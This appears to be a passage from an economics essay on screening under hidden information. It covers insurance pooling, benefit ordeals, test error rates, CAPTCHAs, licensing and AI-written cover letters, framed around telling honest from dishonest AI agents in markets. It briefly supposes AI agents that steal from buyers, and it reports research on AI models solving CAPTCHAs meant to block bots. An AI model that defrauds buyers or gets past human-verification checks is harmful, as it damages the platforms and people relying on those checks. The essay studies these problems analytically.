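The cross-subsidised menu also separates the two types, who choose different policies, and it does about as well as Wilson's pool. Most of the waste in the ordinary separating outcome comes from requiring each group to cover its own costs, because insurers can then keep high-risk buyers out of the low-risk policy only by severely cutting its cover.

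The subsidy helps both types as long as fewer than about 23 per cent of buyers are high-risk. Above that share, it costs low-risk buyers more than the extra cover is worth to them. Even when 20 per cent of buyers are high-risk, a low-risk buyer gains only about 0.03 from the subsidy, while a high-risk buyer gains 1.9.

Selling everyone full cover at one price gives the same average outcome as knowing every buyer's risk perfectly, because buyers bear no risk in either case. Only how much each buyer pays differs. Compared with the separating policies, compulsory full cover raises the total by almost 2 per low-risk buyer, whatever the mix of types. But once more than 12 per cent of buyers are high-risk, low-risk buyers are worse off under compulsory cover and would have to be forced to join.

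Suppose buyers are free to go without insurance and full cover is the only policy on sale. A low-risk buyer will pay at most 19 for it. If more than 18.75 per cent of buyers are high-risk, the average cost rises above 19 and low-risk buyers leave, much as the careful sellers do in Akerlof's market. The separating policies are then an improvement, because low-risk buyers get cover of 10.5 instead of none and high-risk buyers pay 32 in either case.

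### How large is the loss in real markets?

In 2010, Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein and Mark Cullen devised a way to measure the damage from adverse selection. *Empirical Analyses of Selection and Welfare in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2023) explains and reviews the method, which requires data on who buys a policy at different prices and how much those buyers cost to insure. The purchase data give the demand curve, and the cost data give the average cost curve. Researchers can use the two curves to calculate the marginal cost, which is what the next person to join would cost.

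Suppose 30 of the 100 buyers in the earlier example are high-risk and insurers sell only full cover. Everyone values it at more than their own expected claims, so everyone should have it. But the price must be at least the average cost of 20.8, and low-risk buyers will pay only 19. All 70 of them go uninsured and lose 3 each, a total loss of 210. In real data, the loss is the total that buyers who go uninsured would have paid for cover, minus what insuring them would have cost.

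The prices have to vary for reasons unrelated to demand, so Fischer, Frölich and Landmann offered hospital insurance in rural Pakistan at four randomly assigned prices. They predicted each household member's costs from a survey taken beforehand. Average predicted costs were higher among the people who bought at higher prices, which indicates adverse selection in this framework.

Einav and Finkelstein acknowledge that the method takes the policies on offer as given. It can measure the harm to people who are priced out of a policy, but it can't value policies that insurers never offered because they would have attracted high-risk customers. That could be a large omission in markets that work as Rothschild and Stiglitz described.

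Published estimates of the loss are mostly modest. In *Pricing and Welfare in Health Plan Choice*, Bundorf, Levin and Mahoney used data on small employers to estimate a loss of 2 to 11 per cent of the cost of cover, compared with the best feasible pricing. About three quarters of it came from limits on charging employees according to their risk. *The Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information* studies the British market for annuities, which pay a retired person an income for life. Based on how long a guarantee buyers chose for their payments, it estimates a loss of about £127 million a year, or 2 per cent of premiums. It also shows that the size of the loss can't be judged from how strongly riskier people appear to favour more cover.

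Once insurers know who is expensive to cover, those people lose protection that they had while nobody knew. These figures alone therefore don't show that insurers should learn more about their customers.

### Information that arrives too early

People can insure against a risk only while its outcome is unknown, so news that arrives before they insure can make insurance impossible. Economists call this the *Hirshleifer effect*, after the 1971 paper that contains the harvest example.

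Suppose nobody in the worked example knows their type yet, and each person has a 10 per cent chance of being high-risk. If they all buy full cover now, each is sure to end up with 82.4. If they first take a free, accurate test with public results, each has a 90 per cent chance of ending up with 84 and a 10 per cent chance of ending up with 68. The average is still 82.4, but the price each person will pay for insurance is now uncertain, so before the test the prospect is worth only 82.32 to them.

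The outcome is much worse if each person learns their own result and insurers don't. Insurers then sell the separating policies, and the prospect before the test is worth only 80.57. In this example, private results do more than 20 times as much harm as public ones, although the ratio depends on how much people dislike risk and how far apart the types are.

Genetic tests raise this problem. A test has social value if it leads someone to better treatment, which satisfies Hirshleifer's condition that information should affect action, but the same result may make that person expensive to insure. Governments have responded mainly by limiting what insurers can ask for or use. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or refuse cover, but it does not apply to life, disability or long-term care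 insurance. Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 goes further and makes it an offence to require a test, or the results of an earlier one, as a condition of any contract. In the United Kingdom, a 2018 code agreed between the government and insurers let insurers ask for predictive test results only for Huntington's disease, and only for life insurance above £500,000.

All these rules protect people with bad results from higher premiums in the markets they cover. They also create the situation that Rothschild and Stiglitz described, in which buyers know something that insurers can't use. How much this matters should depend on how many buyers have informative results and how much extra cover they can buy. The British threshold therefore makes sense. It pools people who buy ordinary amounts of cover, and lets insurers ask about results for larger policies, where somebody with a bad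 result would gain most from hiding it.

### When better sorting makes a lifetime worse

Health changes over time, so health insurance can produce the Hirshleifer effect every year. If insurers may set premiums according to health, people face *reclassification risk*, the risk of falling ill and paying higher premiums from then on. Banning such pricing removes this risk but brings back adverse selection, because sicker people prefer more generous plans and insurers can't charge them more than healthier people.

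Handel, Hendel and Whinston (2015), in *Equilibria in Health Exchanges*, compared the two costs using three years of insurance choices and medical claims from a large American employer. They used the claims to predict each person's medical costs for the coming year, and the choices to estimate how much people disliked risk. They then simulated a market in which 10,372 people aged 25 to 65 had to buy one of two plans, covering roughly 90 or 60 per cent of medical costs. Because such a market can lack an equilibrium, they used Riley's assumption about how insurers react.

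When insurers had to charge everyone the same price for a given plan, the generous plan, with 90 per cent cover, disappeared from the market and everyone ended up with 60 per cent cover. A person with typical risk aversion and a steady income would have paid $619 a year, about a tenth of average medical spending, to be able to buy the generous plan at its average cost. Adverse selection therefore caused a substantial loss even though everyone had some insurance.

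Handel and colleagues then let insurers divide people into four equal groups by predicted health costs. More people bought the generous plan, and the market worked better within any single year but far worse over a lifetime. A 25-year-old who didn't yet know how their health would develop would have paid $3,082 a year until age 65 to return to uniform prices. That is about five times the loss from adverse selection and half of average medical spending. With 20 groups instead of four, the loss was almost three times as large.

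The premiums explain why. In a variant where the cheaper plan covered 80 per cent of costs, the healthiest quarter could buy it for $652 a year, while the sickest quarter paid $10,945.

A market can sell more generous insurance and still leave people worse off. In another variant, the cheaper plan covered only 20 per cent of costs instead of 60 per cent, and 72 per cent of people bought the 90 per cent plan, which nobody had bought before. But the remaining 28 per cent had very little protection, and a typical person with a steady income was $572 a year worse off than when everybody had the 60 per cent plan.

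Managers were an exception because their incomes rose steeply with age. If they couldn't borrow, they preferred health-based prices by $886 a year, since these made insurance cheaper while they were young and poorer. That advantage disappeared once insurers could charge by age. The main conclusion also held when people could save and borrow.

I would treat the exact ratio of five to one with some caution, because it comes from employees of one firm and assumes that the risk aversion they showed in choosing a plan also applies to much larger losses. Handel and colleagues admit that this assumption can give implausibly large results. Bundorf and colleagues had found much smaller costs from reclassification, but their model capped premiums at twice the spending of the average person in a plan, included a cheap plan that anyone could switch to, and covered only two years in a young and healthy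 population. I find it plausible that reclassification costs more than adverse selection when people face uncapped, health-based prices for decades, though it may not in a market with tight limits on prices.

The result also depends on when one measures welfare. Once everyone knows their health, a higher premium for the sick looks like a transfer between customers that leaves total surplus unchanged. Before anyone knows, the possibility of a higher premium is a risk that people would pay to avoid. In principle they could insure against that risk even when prices depend on health. Handel and colleagues cite John Cochrane's 1995 work on yearly contracts that pay for medical care and also compensate customers whose health worsens and whose future premiums therefore rise. But both insurers and customers must be able to commit to the payments, including healthy customers who might prefer to leave.

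### What happens when sorting by category is banned

If a regulator forbids insurers to use a characteristic, insurers may look for another way to separate the same people. *Redistribution by insurance market regulation* (Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild, 2009) studies this in the British annuity market, where workers with certain pension savings had to buy an annuity when they retired. For an annuity seller, a high-risk customer is one who will live a long time. Women live longer on average, so they got smaller yearly payments than men for the same sum.

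Finkelstein and colleagues fitted a model with two hidden types, short-lived and long-lived, to data on British annuitants, and used it to predict the effects of a ban on pricing by sex. If everyone had to buy the same annuity, the ban would transfer the equivalent of 7.1 per cent of retirement wealth to each woman. But insurers can also offer annuities that pay more at first and less later, which appeal to people who expect to die sooner. In the central estimate, these annuities would undo about half of the transfer, leaving 3.4 per cent.

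The ban wasted very little, about 0.025 per cent of retirement wealth. When the model allowed only annuities whose payments rose or fell at a constant rate, the waste was about five times as large, though still small. When annuitants had no hidden savings, the ban had no effect. Insurers could then offer short-lived people level payments that dropped sharply at a very old age. Few short-lived people would reach that age, so the drop cost them almost nothing, but it was enough to deter long-lived people. Screening can cause very little waste if the burden falls almost entirely on the people it is meant to deter.

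The waste was low in large part because everyone had to buy an annuity. Finkelstein and colleagues warn that in a voluntary market, some men might stop buying them after a ban, which could make the ban much more costly.

Economic theory also offers a strong argument against such bans. Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow showed in 1986 that if insurers can observe a category for free, letting them use it could make everyone better off, even if the category predicts risk imperfectly. A planner with this extra information can still do everything that was possible before, by ignoring the category, and can also do some new things.

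The worked example shows how this could happen. Under the cross-subsidised menu, low-risk buyers have 82.7 and high-risk buyers have 76.9. Suppose insurers can see everyone's risk and sell full cover at cost, which leaves low-risk buyers with 84 and high-risk buyers with 68. If the government then takes 1.1 from each of the 90 low-risk buyers and divides the money among the 10 high-risk buyers, low-risk buyers end up with 82.9 and high-risk buyers with 77.9. Both groups are better off than under the menu, because low-risk buyers no longer have to accept partial cover to show that they are low-risk.

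Without that tax, high-risk buyers lose 8.9 each. This is why Michael Hoy had reached a less definite answer in 1982. According to *The efficiency of voluntary risk classification in insurance markets*, he concluded that categories may produce losers as well as winners, depending on the type of equilibrium assumed. Hoy studied what the market would do with the information, whereas Crocker and Snow's question was how much a well-run system could achieve with it.

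Crocker and Snow thought a ban might be justified if using the category was costly. *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets* (2011) argues that a ban is inefficient even then, meaning that some other feasible policy could make everyone better off, though lifting the ban alone might not. Dionne and Rothschild (2014), in *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans*, accept that classification can make markets more efficient but add that it may have unfair effects. I think the practical question is whether anyone will actually compensate the people who lose from classification. Nobody did in the market that Handel and colleagues simulated, which is why more accurate prices left most people worse off.

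### How far this applies to actors who intend harm

A high-risk buyer has usually done nothing wrong. Pooling transfers money to them from luckier people, and most people would want this form of insurance if they didn't know how healthy they would be. A dishonest agent's operator has no similar claim. Pooling gives that operator access to victims, and in the base example each dishonest agent destroys 100 units of value that no transfer can restore. Pooling may also increase the number of dishonest agents, because people take up fraud when it is profitable, whereas cheap insurance does not cause anyone to inherit a disease.

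Honest operators do face one risk that resembles reclassification. A faulty test may label their agents dishonest, and the more buyers rely on the test, the more business the operators will lose. Pooling protects them against this, which is a benefit even when some of the other agents in the pool steal.

The drawback of separating people by restricting what they can buy applies quite directly to AI agents. An agent might show that it is honest by accepting a low spending limit or late payment, terms that would make cheating unprofitable. It then has to work under those restrictions, just as a low-risk insurance buyer has to accept limited cover.

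Cross-subsidies carry over only partly to AI agents. In insurance, they work because insurers can offer high-risk buyers a deal good enough that they don't pose as low-risk ones. People hiring AI agents could do the same for a careless agent by giving it easy work at a fair price. For an agent that steals, the equivalent would be a payment not to steal, which would attract more thieves.

Most platforms would rather offer nothing to an agent they know is dishonest, but a menu of contracts separates types less well when one type gets nothing. If insurers in the worked example refused to cover anyone who admitted to being high-risk, high-risk buyers would want even the smallest policy priced for low-risk buyers, and low-risk buyers would lose even their 10.5. Anyone who wants to exclude dishonest agents completely therefore needs a test that can detect them, because no menu of contracts will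 lead them to identify themselves.

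## What do checks cost the honest, and whom do they wrongly turn away?

Anyone who tests for dishonest agents has to check every agent, and most will be honest. Honest operators bear the burden of the check, and some fail it or give up partway. In public benefits, where economists have studied this closely, the burden can be deliberate. An *ordeal*, as economists call a hassle such as a long form or a trip to an office, may put off people who don't much need the benefit.

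### When a hassle discourages the right people

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, gave the standard argument for ordeals, which are burdens placed on applicants to screen them. A government wants to help people in need but can't observe need directly, so others may pose as needy. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another would gain 10. If applying reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units, only the first applies, and no official has to examine either of them.

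The first applicant loses 11 to the ordeal and the second loses a benefit worth 10, so the ordeal raises welfare only if the government saves more than 21 by not paying the second. If there are nine applicants of the first kind for each of the second, it has to save more than 109. But a benefit that costs more than 109 to provide and is worth at most 100 shouldn't be offered at all. An ordeal is therefore a poor tool when the programme is meant for nearly everyone who applies.

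Nichols and Zeckhauser made a stronger claim for milder restrictions. In one example, a tax on a high-wage worker pays for a transfer to a low-wage worker, but the high-wage worker may work less in order to collect the transfer. Capping the recipient's earnings at 3.6, when they would have chosen about 4.4, makes this less attractive. The transfer can then rise from 1.25 to 1.575, which leaves the recipient better off despite the cap. A small restriction barely hurts the low-wage worker, who is close to their preferred choice, but it hurts a high-wage worker who is pretending to have a low wage more, because they are already far from theirs. A queue lacks this advantage because the first minute of waiting is as wasteful as any later one. In the example, the cap adds only about a tenth of the scheme's total gain.

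They concluded that any such restriction must burden impostors substantially more than it burdens the intended recipients. They thought a rule that insurance pays only for treatment in hospital might pass this test, because most seriously ill people would rather be in hospital. The rule can still go wrong in particular cases. One girl with viral encephalitis preferred to be at home, but Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, would cover her only in hospital until President Reagan had the requirement waived.

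A hassle that takes everyone the same effort can also work if impostors have less to gain than honest users. A spammer who earns a tenth of a cent from each email account will give up over a form that takes half a cent's worth of effort, while somebody who wants one account for personal use will hardly notice it. In the base example, dishonest agents have more to gain. Each honest agent creates 10 units of value, while a dishonest one might bring its operator 30. A hassle that took 11 units' worth of effort from every operator would drive out all the honest ones and leave the dishonest ones.

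### Whom hassles discourage in practice

*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) tested the theory on American disability benefits. Local Social Security offices help people apply but don't decide who is medically eligible, so closing one makes applying harder without changing the medical standard. The paper compared areas whose nearest office had closed with areas whose nearest office closed several years later.

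Applications fell by 10 per cent, but the number of people who obtained benefits fell by 16 per cent. In an average postal area, that meant 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer approvals each quarter. If the closings didn't change the prospects of those who still applied, about four in five of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with roughly half of all applications before. The effect was largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

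So the hassle discouraged the wrong people. Nichols and Zeckhauser had assumed that applying takes time, which is worth more to people who can earn more. Deshpande and Li show in an appendix that the same model gives the opposite result if applying takes mental effort, which may be harder for the people the programme is meant to help. A disability claim involves detailed forms about medication, treatment and work history. The extra time was modest, since people drove about 10 minutes further and waited about 5 minutes longer at neighbouring offices. Time alone could explain the fall in applications only if the people who gave up valued theirs at $100 an hour.

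Deshpande and Li estimate that closing 118 offices cost society 5.4 times what it saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. This estimate assumes the government's standard for who deserves benefits is correct. If only the most severely disabled people count as deserving, the closings produce a net gain. The number of people an ordeal wrongs therefore depends both on how many it discourages and on a moral judgment about who deserves help.

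Ordeals have sometimes deterred mainly the people with less need. Deshpande and Li describe a field experiment by Alatas and colleagues in Indonesia, where some households had to apply for a welfare programme in person and others were enrolled automatically. The application requirement mostly deterred richer households, as the theory predicts. In another experiment, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo helped Americans apply for food assistance. The people who joined as a result were healthier and qualified for smaller payments than the usual recipients, so the hassles had apparently been keeping out people with less need. These results don't contradict the disability study, since the programmes asked different things of different people, but they mean we can't assume whether a new hassle will improve targeting or worsen it.

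A hassle can do harm even when it discourages the people who value a benefit least. Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner studied such a case in Massachusetts in a 2025 paper in the *American Economic Review*. The state had automatically enrolled some people in free health insurance, then began requiring them to choose a plan themselves. Enrolment fell by 33 per cent, and the people who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor. Healthy people gain less from insurance, but they also cost less to insure, so the state saves little by losing them. In the earlier example, suppose the person who gains 10 from the benefit costs only 5 to serve. Discouraging that person then loses 5, not counting the hassle to anyone else.

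### Why most of those who fail a test may be honest

A test that examines people directly doesn't rely on their giving up, but it makes mistakes. How many of the agents that fail are honest depends on the *base rate*, which is how common dishonest agents are. Suppose a test catches 95 per cent of dishonest agents and wrongly fails 5 per cent of honest ones.

| Dishonest agents in 10,000 | Dishonest agents that fail | Honest agents that fail | Honest share of failures |
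|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 400 | 17% |
| 500 | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 20 | 19 | 499 | 96% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. When dishonest agents are rare, though, even a test with a small error rate fails more honest agents than dishonest ones, because there are so many more honest agents. With 100 dishonest agents in 10,000, the test would have to fail fewer than 1 per cent of honest agents before most failures were dishonest. Platforms that remove accounts for abuse have the same problem.

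A high share of honest agents among those refused doesn't by itself make a test harmful. In the base example, an honest agent creates 10 and a dishonest one destroys 100, so before counting the cost of testing, it is worth refusing up to ten honest agents to stop one dishonest agent. The test in the third row refuses about five for each one it stops, which is within that limit. The test in the last row refuses 26, which is far too many. An operator wrongly refused may reasonably object in either case, and the 84 per cent figure is a good reason to let operators appeal.

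### How many honest agents can a market afford to refuse?

The base example had 950 honest agents and 50 dishonest ones, and the market was worth 4,500 with no test. A perfect test costing 3 per honest agent raised that to 6,650. If one in five dishonest agents passes the test, those ten do 100 units of damage each, and the total falls to 5,650. Each honest agent wrongly turned away lowers the total by another 10.

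| Honest agents refused | Value from honest agents | Remaining harm | Cost of tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 1,000 | 2,850 | 5,650 |
| 5% | 9,025 | 1,000 | 2,850 | 5,175 |
| 12.1% | 8,350 | 1,000 | 2,850 | 4,500 |
| 20% | 7,600 | 1,000 | 2,850 | 3,750 |

If the test refuses more than about 12 per cent of honest agents, or 115 of them, the market is worse off than with no test. The limit falls to 10.5 per cent if the dishonest agents' operators also spend 3 each on the test. At the 12 per cent limit, the test refuses fewer than three honest agents for every dishonest one it stops, well below the ratio of ten to one. The limit is much lower than that ratio suggests because the cost of testing uses up most of the gain.

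### What it costs to prove that you are human

For more than twenty years, websites have asked visitors to prove that they are people, so there is good evidence on how one kind of check burdens honest users. A CAPTCHA is a short test, such as typing distorted letters or picking out certain pictures, that should be easy for people and hard for programs. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve ten CAPTCHAs each and compared their results with those of bots in published attacks.

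| Type of test | Human time | Human accuracy | Bot time | Bot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
| Google's reCAPTCHA, images | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha, images | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

(For distorted text, human accuracy is how often participants agreed with each other.) These tests fail Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition outright because they are at least as much trouble for a person as for a good program, and the program is more likely to pass. They may still stop crude bots whose operators haven't added a solver.

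Each person loses little time to these checks. In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) timed more than 3,600 people, nearly all students, who met reCAPTCHA while creating or recovering a university account and didn't know they were being studied. The test took 3.5 seconds on average, under 2 when ticking a box was enough and about 10 when Google also showed pictures. At the American minimum wage, 3.5 seconds is worth less than a cent. But people have solved so many of these tests that the researchers put the total at 819 million hours, worth at least $6.1 billion. This is a rough estimate based on a 2010 report of 100 million users a day, and judging whether the tests were worth it would also require an estimate of the abuse they prevented. The researchers believe that reCAPTCHA provides no real security and want websites to drop it.

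CAPTCHAs may do more harm by driving honest users away than by taking up their time. In a follow-up to the study of 1,400 people, 174 of the 574 participants who started (30 per cent) left before the end, even though they were being paid. Those who were given the tests while filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to leave as those who had agreed just to solve CAPTCHAs. Participants faced ten tests in a row, which is more tiresome than the one or two on a normal website, so 30 per cent is probably too high for everyday use. United Nations University cites one sign-up form whose completion rate rose from 48 to 64 per cent after its owner replaced the CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection. If the extra sign-ups were all people rather than bots, the old form had been losing a quarter of those who would otherwise have joined, but this is a single second-hand case.

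Designers have responded to better AI with harder tests. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, found that leading models could solve many existing puzzles 80 to 100 per cent of the time, and built 27 new kinds, such as counting the holes in a shape or assembling a jigsaw of moving pictures. The best model solved 5.9 per cent of the new puzzles, at about $23 per puzzle, while people needed 31 seconds on average. At least for now, the new puzzles burden impostors more than honest people. However, the models dated from late 2025, and when Liu and colleagues gave one of them a hint for each kind of puzzle, its success rate on one kind rose from 15 to 100 per cent.

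The people who did best on the new puzzles had a background in computer science and solved 98.8 per cent of them. Eight people without that background solved 85.2 per cent. The only participant in their eighties had the lowest score, 66.7 per cent. One person is weak evidence, but the earlier study of 1,400 people also found that solving times rose by about 0.09 seconds per year of age.

People who can't see picture-based checks often depend on an audio version. Bao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Being Wrong Is Right*, built audio tests around sounds that people reliably mishear. The correct answer is the one a human listener would give, so a program that analyses the recording accurately gets it wrong. The strictest version requires two such tests, and no AI attack passed it more than 3 per cent of the time. However, 24 per cent of the 50 people who tried it also failed, and it took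 a median of 81.7 seconds. Five of the nine older audio designs in the study turned away more than 60 per cent of people, and one turned away 94 per cent. All 50 participants were adult native speakers of English, so the rates for other users could well be higher.

Suppose a test in the base example had the error rates of that strictest version and cost 3 per honest agent. It would stop nearly all the harm, but the total would be 4,220, less than with no test. If failures were pure chance and agents had a second attempt, only about 6 per cent of honest agents would fail twice, and the total would rise to about 5,120 even after subtracting the cost of the extra tests. But someone who fails because of poor hearing will probably fail again, so retries do little for the people whom the test suits worst.

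Alternatives to the usual puzzles can also turn away honest users. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) describes a cookie meant to let hCaptcha users skip the challenge. Users report endless error messages when they try to set it up. Sites that haven't enabled a text version send them back to an image test that doesn't work with screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people.

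### The people who never appear in the error rate

A check with a fixed price is hardest on operators who expect few jobs. Suppose an attestation costs 500 however much work the agent does, and an honest operator earns 5 per job. An operator with 10,000 jobs pays 1 per cent of its earnings. One that expects 80 jobs would earn only 400, so it doesn't apply, and many newcomers to agent markets would be in that position. Making the check more accurate wouldn't help these operators, because they never take it.

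Such an operator does not appear in the usual statistics, because a tester calculates its error rate only from the people who take the test. If 190 of the 950 honest operators in the base example skip the test, and it wrongly fails 5 per cent of the other 760, the tester will report an error rate of 5 per cent. But the market has lost 228 honest agents, or 24 per cent. If one in five dishonest agents still passes, the market is worth 3,940, well below the 4,500 it was worth with no test. Someone who relied on the reported error rate would expect the test to produce a comfortable gain.

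Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues warned of this gap, saying that their main results describe people willing to solve CAPTCHAs, not users in general. The disability figures could mislead an official even more. After an office closed, the share of applicants who obtained benefits fell by about 7 per cent because people with stronger cases had stopped applying. An official who saw only that share might conclude that people with weaker cases had started applying. Deshpande and Li could detect the missing applicants only because they knew how many people applied in similar areas where the office was still open.

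## Do licences, diplomas and quality seals leave people better off?

Governments, schools and private firms have long certified workers and businesses, and economists have estimated how some of these schemes affect total surplus. The most common is the occupational licence, a government permit that people need to do a certain job legally. About one in five American workers aged 16 to 64 holds one. Applicants usually have to complete a set course of training and pass an exam, so a licence combines a diploma and a test with a ban on doing the job without them.

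### Licences that only some states require

Licensed workers are older, better educated and different in many other ways from unlicensed ones, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the effect of licensing. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) instead compared states that license an occupation with states that don't. Texas, for example, licenses opticians and Louisiana doesn't. Using survey data on 624,723 workers from 2015 to 2018, they asked, in effect, whether opticians' pay, relative to that of other workers in the same state, is higher in Texas than in Louisiana. This isolates the effect of the licence only if states' licensing decisions are unrelated to other influences on pay and jobs. Kleiner and Soltas admit that they don't fully understand why states differ, but the effect on wages changed little when they allowed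 for unions, private certificates and each state's mix of occupations.

One study found that licensing everyone in an occupation, compared with licensing nobody, raises hourly wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent. But it also reduces the number of people doing the job by 29 per cent, and those who do it start about 1.1 years later.

Kleiner and Soltas infer welfare from what people choose. If higher wages fully made up for the required training, a licensed occupation would attract as many people as it would without licensing. It attracts far fewer, so licensing must leave workers worse off. Similarly, if customers thought the better service was worth the higher price, they would spend at least as much on it. Spending seems to fall by about a tenth, which suggests that customers are worse off too, although this estimate is imprecise.

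To estimate these losses, they also needed to know how attached workers are to their occupations and how easily customers switch to something else, so they took a range of values from earlier research. With the middle values, licensing reduces *occupational surplus*, the total gain to workers and customers from trade in that occupation's services, by about 12 per cent. Workers bear about 70 per cent of the loss and customers 30 per cent, though the customers' loss is too small to distinguish from zero. With the other values, the total loss ranges from about 8 to 22 per cent.

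Customers are willing to pay more for licensed workers, but this offsets only about 80 per cent of the price increase, which leaves them slightly worse off. Training costs workers about 11 per cent of their lifetime income, and higher wages make up for only about 60 per cent of that. In these occupations, the licence improves the service, but the improvement is worth less than the licence costs to obtain.

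Much of this cost goes on diplomas. Licensing shifts people from high-school and bachelor's degrees to vocational and graduate degrees tied to one occupation. A year of required training raises what customers will pay by about 6 per cent, whereas Spence assumed that education adds nothing to what workers produce. But a licence, unlike general schooling, loses its value when a worker changes occupation and often when they change state, and 11 per cent of licensed workers do one or the other each year.

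The fall in employment is the weakest part of the estimate. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within the same state, the fall shrank from 29 to 8 per cent and was no longer clearly different from zero. They calculate workers' losses directly from this number, so the 12 per cent figure could be too high, although workers lost something in every version they tried.

### Where licensing probably helps

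The 12 per cent loss applies only to occupations that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers value licensing more in occupations that more states license. If this trend extends to all occupations, licensing would add nothing to customers' willingness to pay in occupations that no state licenses, such as waiting tables, but would raise it by about 50 per cent in those that every state licenses, such as medicine and law. That would be enough for licensing to raise welfare in medicine and law. This is an extrapolation, because no state has unlicensed doctors to compare with licensed ones.

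Midwifery provides more direct evidence. D. Mark Anderson, Ryan Brown, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Daniel Rees studied early American midwifery laws and found that licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths. Their result covers one occupation, in which bad practitioners could kill and patients might have been unable to recognise them.

Kleiner and Soltas's method could miss a benefit of this kind. It measures quality by what customers are willing to pay, which works only if customers know what the training is worth to them. It also leaves out harm to third parties, such as people walking past a badly run building site. The result would reverse only if the benefit to others were about as large as the benefit to customers. Kleiner and Soltas find this implausible for occupations like barbering, but say there is little evidence either way.

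So the two findings are compatible. Licensing seems worthwhile where mistakes are severe and hard for customers to foresee, but not where customers can judge the work reasonably well or a mistake does them little harm.

### What happened when cover letters stopped being informative

Economists can also learn how useful a signal was by studying what happens when it stops working. On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. An employer may receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. A letter that addressed the details of the job used to suggest that the applicant had put some effort into applying, but language models can now write such a letter for anyone.

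In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on the site, using a language model to rate how closely each letter fitted its job and click data to time how long applicants spent on it. Before language models, a letter one standard deviation better than another improved the applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favour better letters, which took more effort, because applicants who made more effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models became common, employers gave much less weight to the letters, which no longer predicted whether the applicant would complete the job.

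Language models may also have changed what freelancers can do and what jobs employers post. To isolate the effect of the letters, Galdin and Silbert built a model in which able workers find it easier to write a good letter, just as able workers in Spence's model find education easier. They fitted it to data from before language models. In the fitted model, letter quality has a correlation of 0.55 with ability, while reputation and other visible traits explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without letters.

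| | Change when letters carry no information |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5% |
| Workers' surplus | −4% |
| Employers' surplus | Up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | −1% |

The letters strongly affected who got hired, but they raised total surplus by only about 1 per cent. One reason is that employers filled nearly as many jobs without them. The share of posts that led to a hire was 40.2 per cent, compared with 40.9 per cent before. The most able workers also kept about four fifths of the jobs they would have had with letters. Employers hired less able workers on average but paid them less, and lower pay is a transfer from workers to employers that doesn't change total surplus. Applicants also no longer had to put effort into letters.

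The less able workers also tended to give up less by taking a job. Suppose an able freelancer does work worth 200 to the employer and gives up 100 to do it, while a less able one does work worth 150 and gives up 60. The able freelancer's work is worth 50 more, but hiring the less able one loses only 10, because the trade creates a gain of 90 instead of 100. If ten applicants each put effort worth 0.8 into an application letter, their effort totals 8 and sorting produces a net gain of 2. If they each put in 1.2, the total is 12 and sorting produces a net loss of 2, even though it still picks the better worker.

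Employers in the simulation also made some more expensive mistakes. Without the letters, they hired workers who were both the least able and the most costly 39 per cent more often, though still rarely. Galdin and Silbert estimate that ability and cost are only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.19. If able workers had also been the cheapest, employers could have found them by choosing the lowest price, and losing the letters would have mattered even less.

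Galdin and Silbert also simulated a full-information market, where employers see each applicant's ability directly and nobody has to prove it. This shows what sorting could achieve if it took no effort. In the market with letters, employers misjudge some applicants and all applicants spend effort on writing. Removing the letters causes more misjudgements but saves that effort. The 1 per cent loss is the difference between these two larger effects, so it is a poor guide to how much a signal would help if it took less effort or was more accurate.

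The simulation treats each job separately, so it leaves out the value of a first job to a newcomer who needs reviews. Galdin and Silbert think this value explains why more than a quarter of workers in their estimates seem willing to pay to be hired. If able newcomers leave the site because they can no longer stand out, the loss over several years could be larger than 1 per cent.

### What employers did instead

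*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines 5 million letters for more than 100,000 jobs on the same site, which introduced its own letter-writing tool in April 2023. Only members on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had. After the launch, freelancers used it for 17 per cent of all letters, and the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 51 per cent. GPT-4 had been released a month earlier, so it is hard to know how much of this fall was due to the site's tool.

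Employers relied somewhat more on past reviews, whose correlation with replies rose by 5 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in how often employers interviewed or hired anyone, or in how often freelancers completed the job, though they call this result preliminary. It fits the small change in total surplus in the simulation. Reviews are harder to fake than letters, but relying on them favours established freelancers over newcomers.

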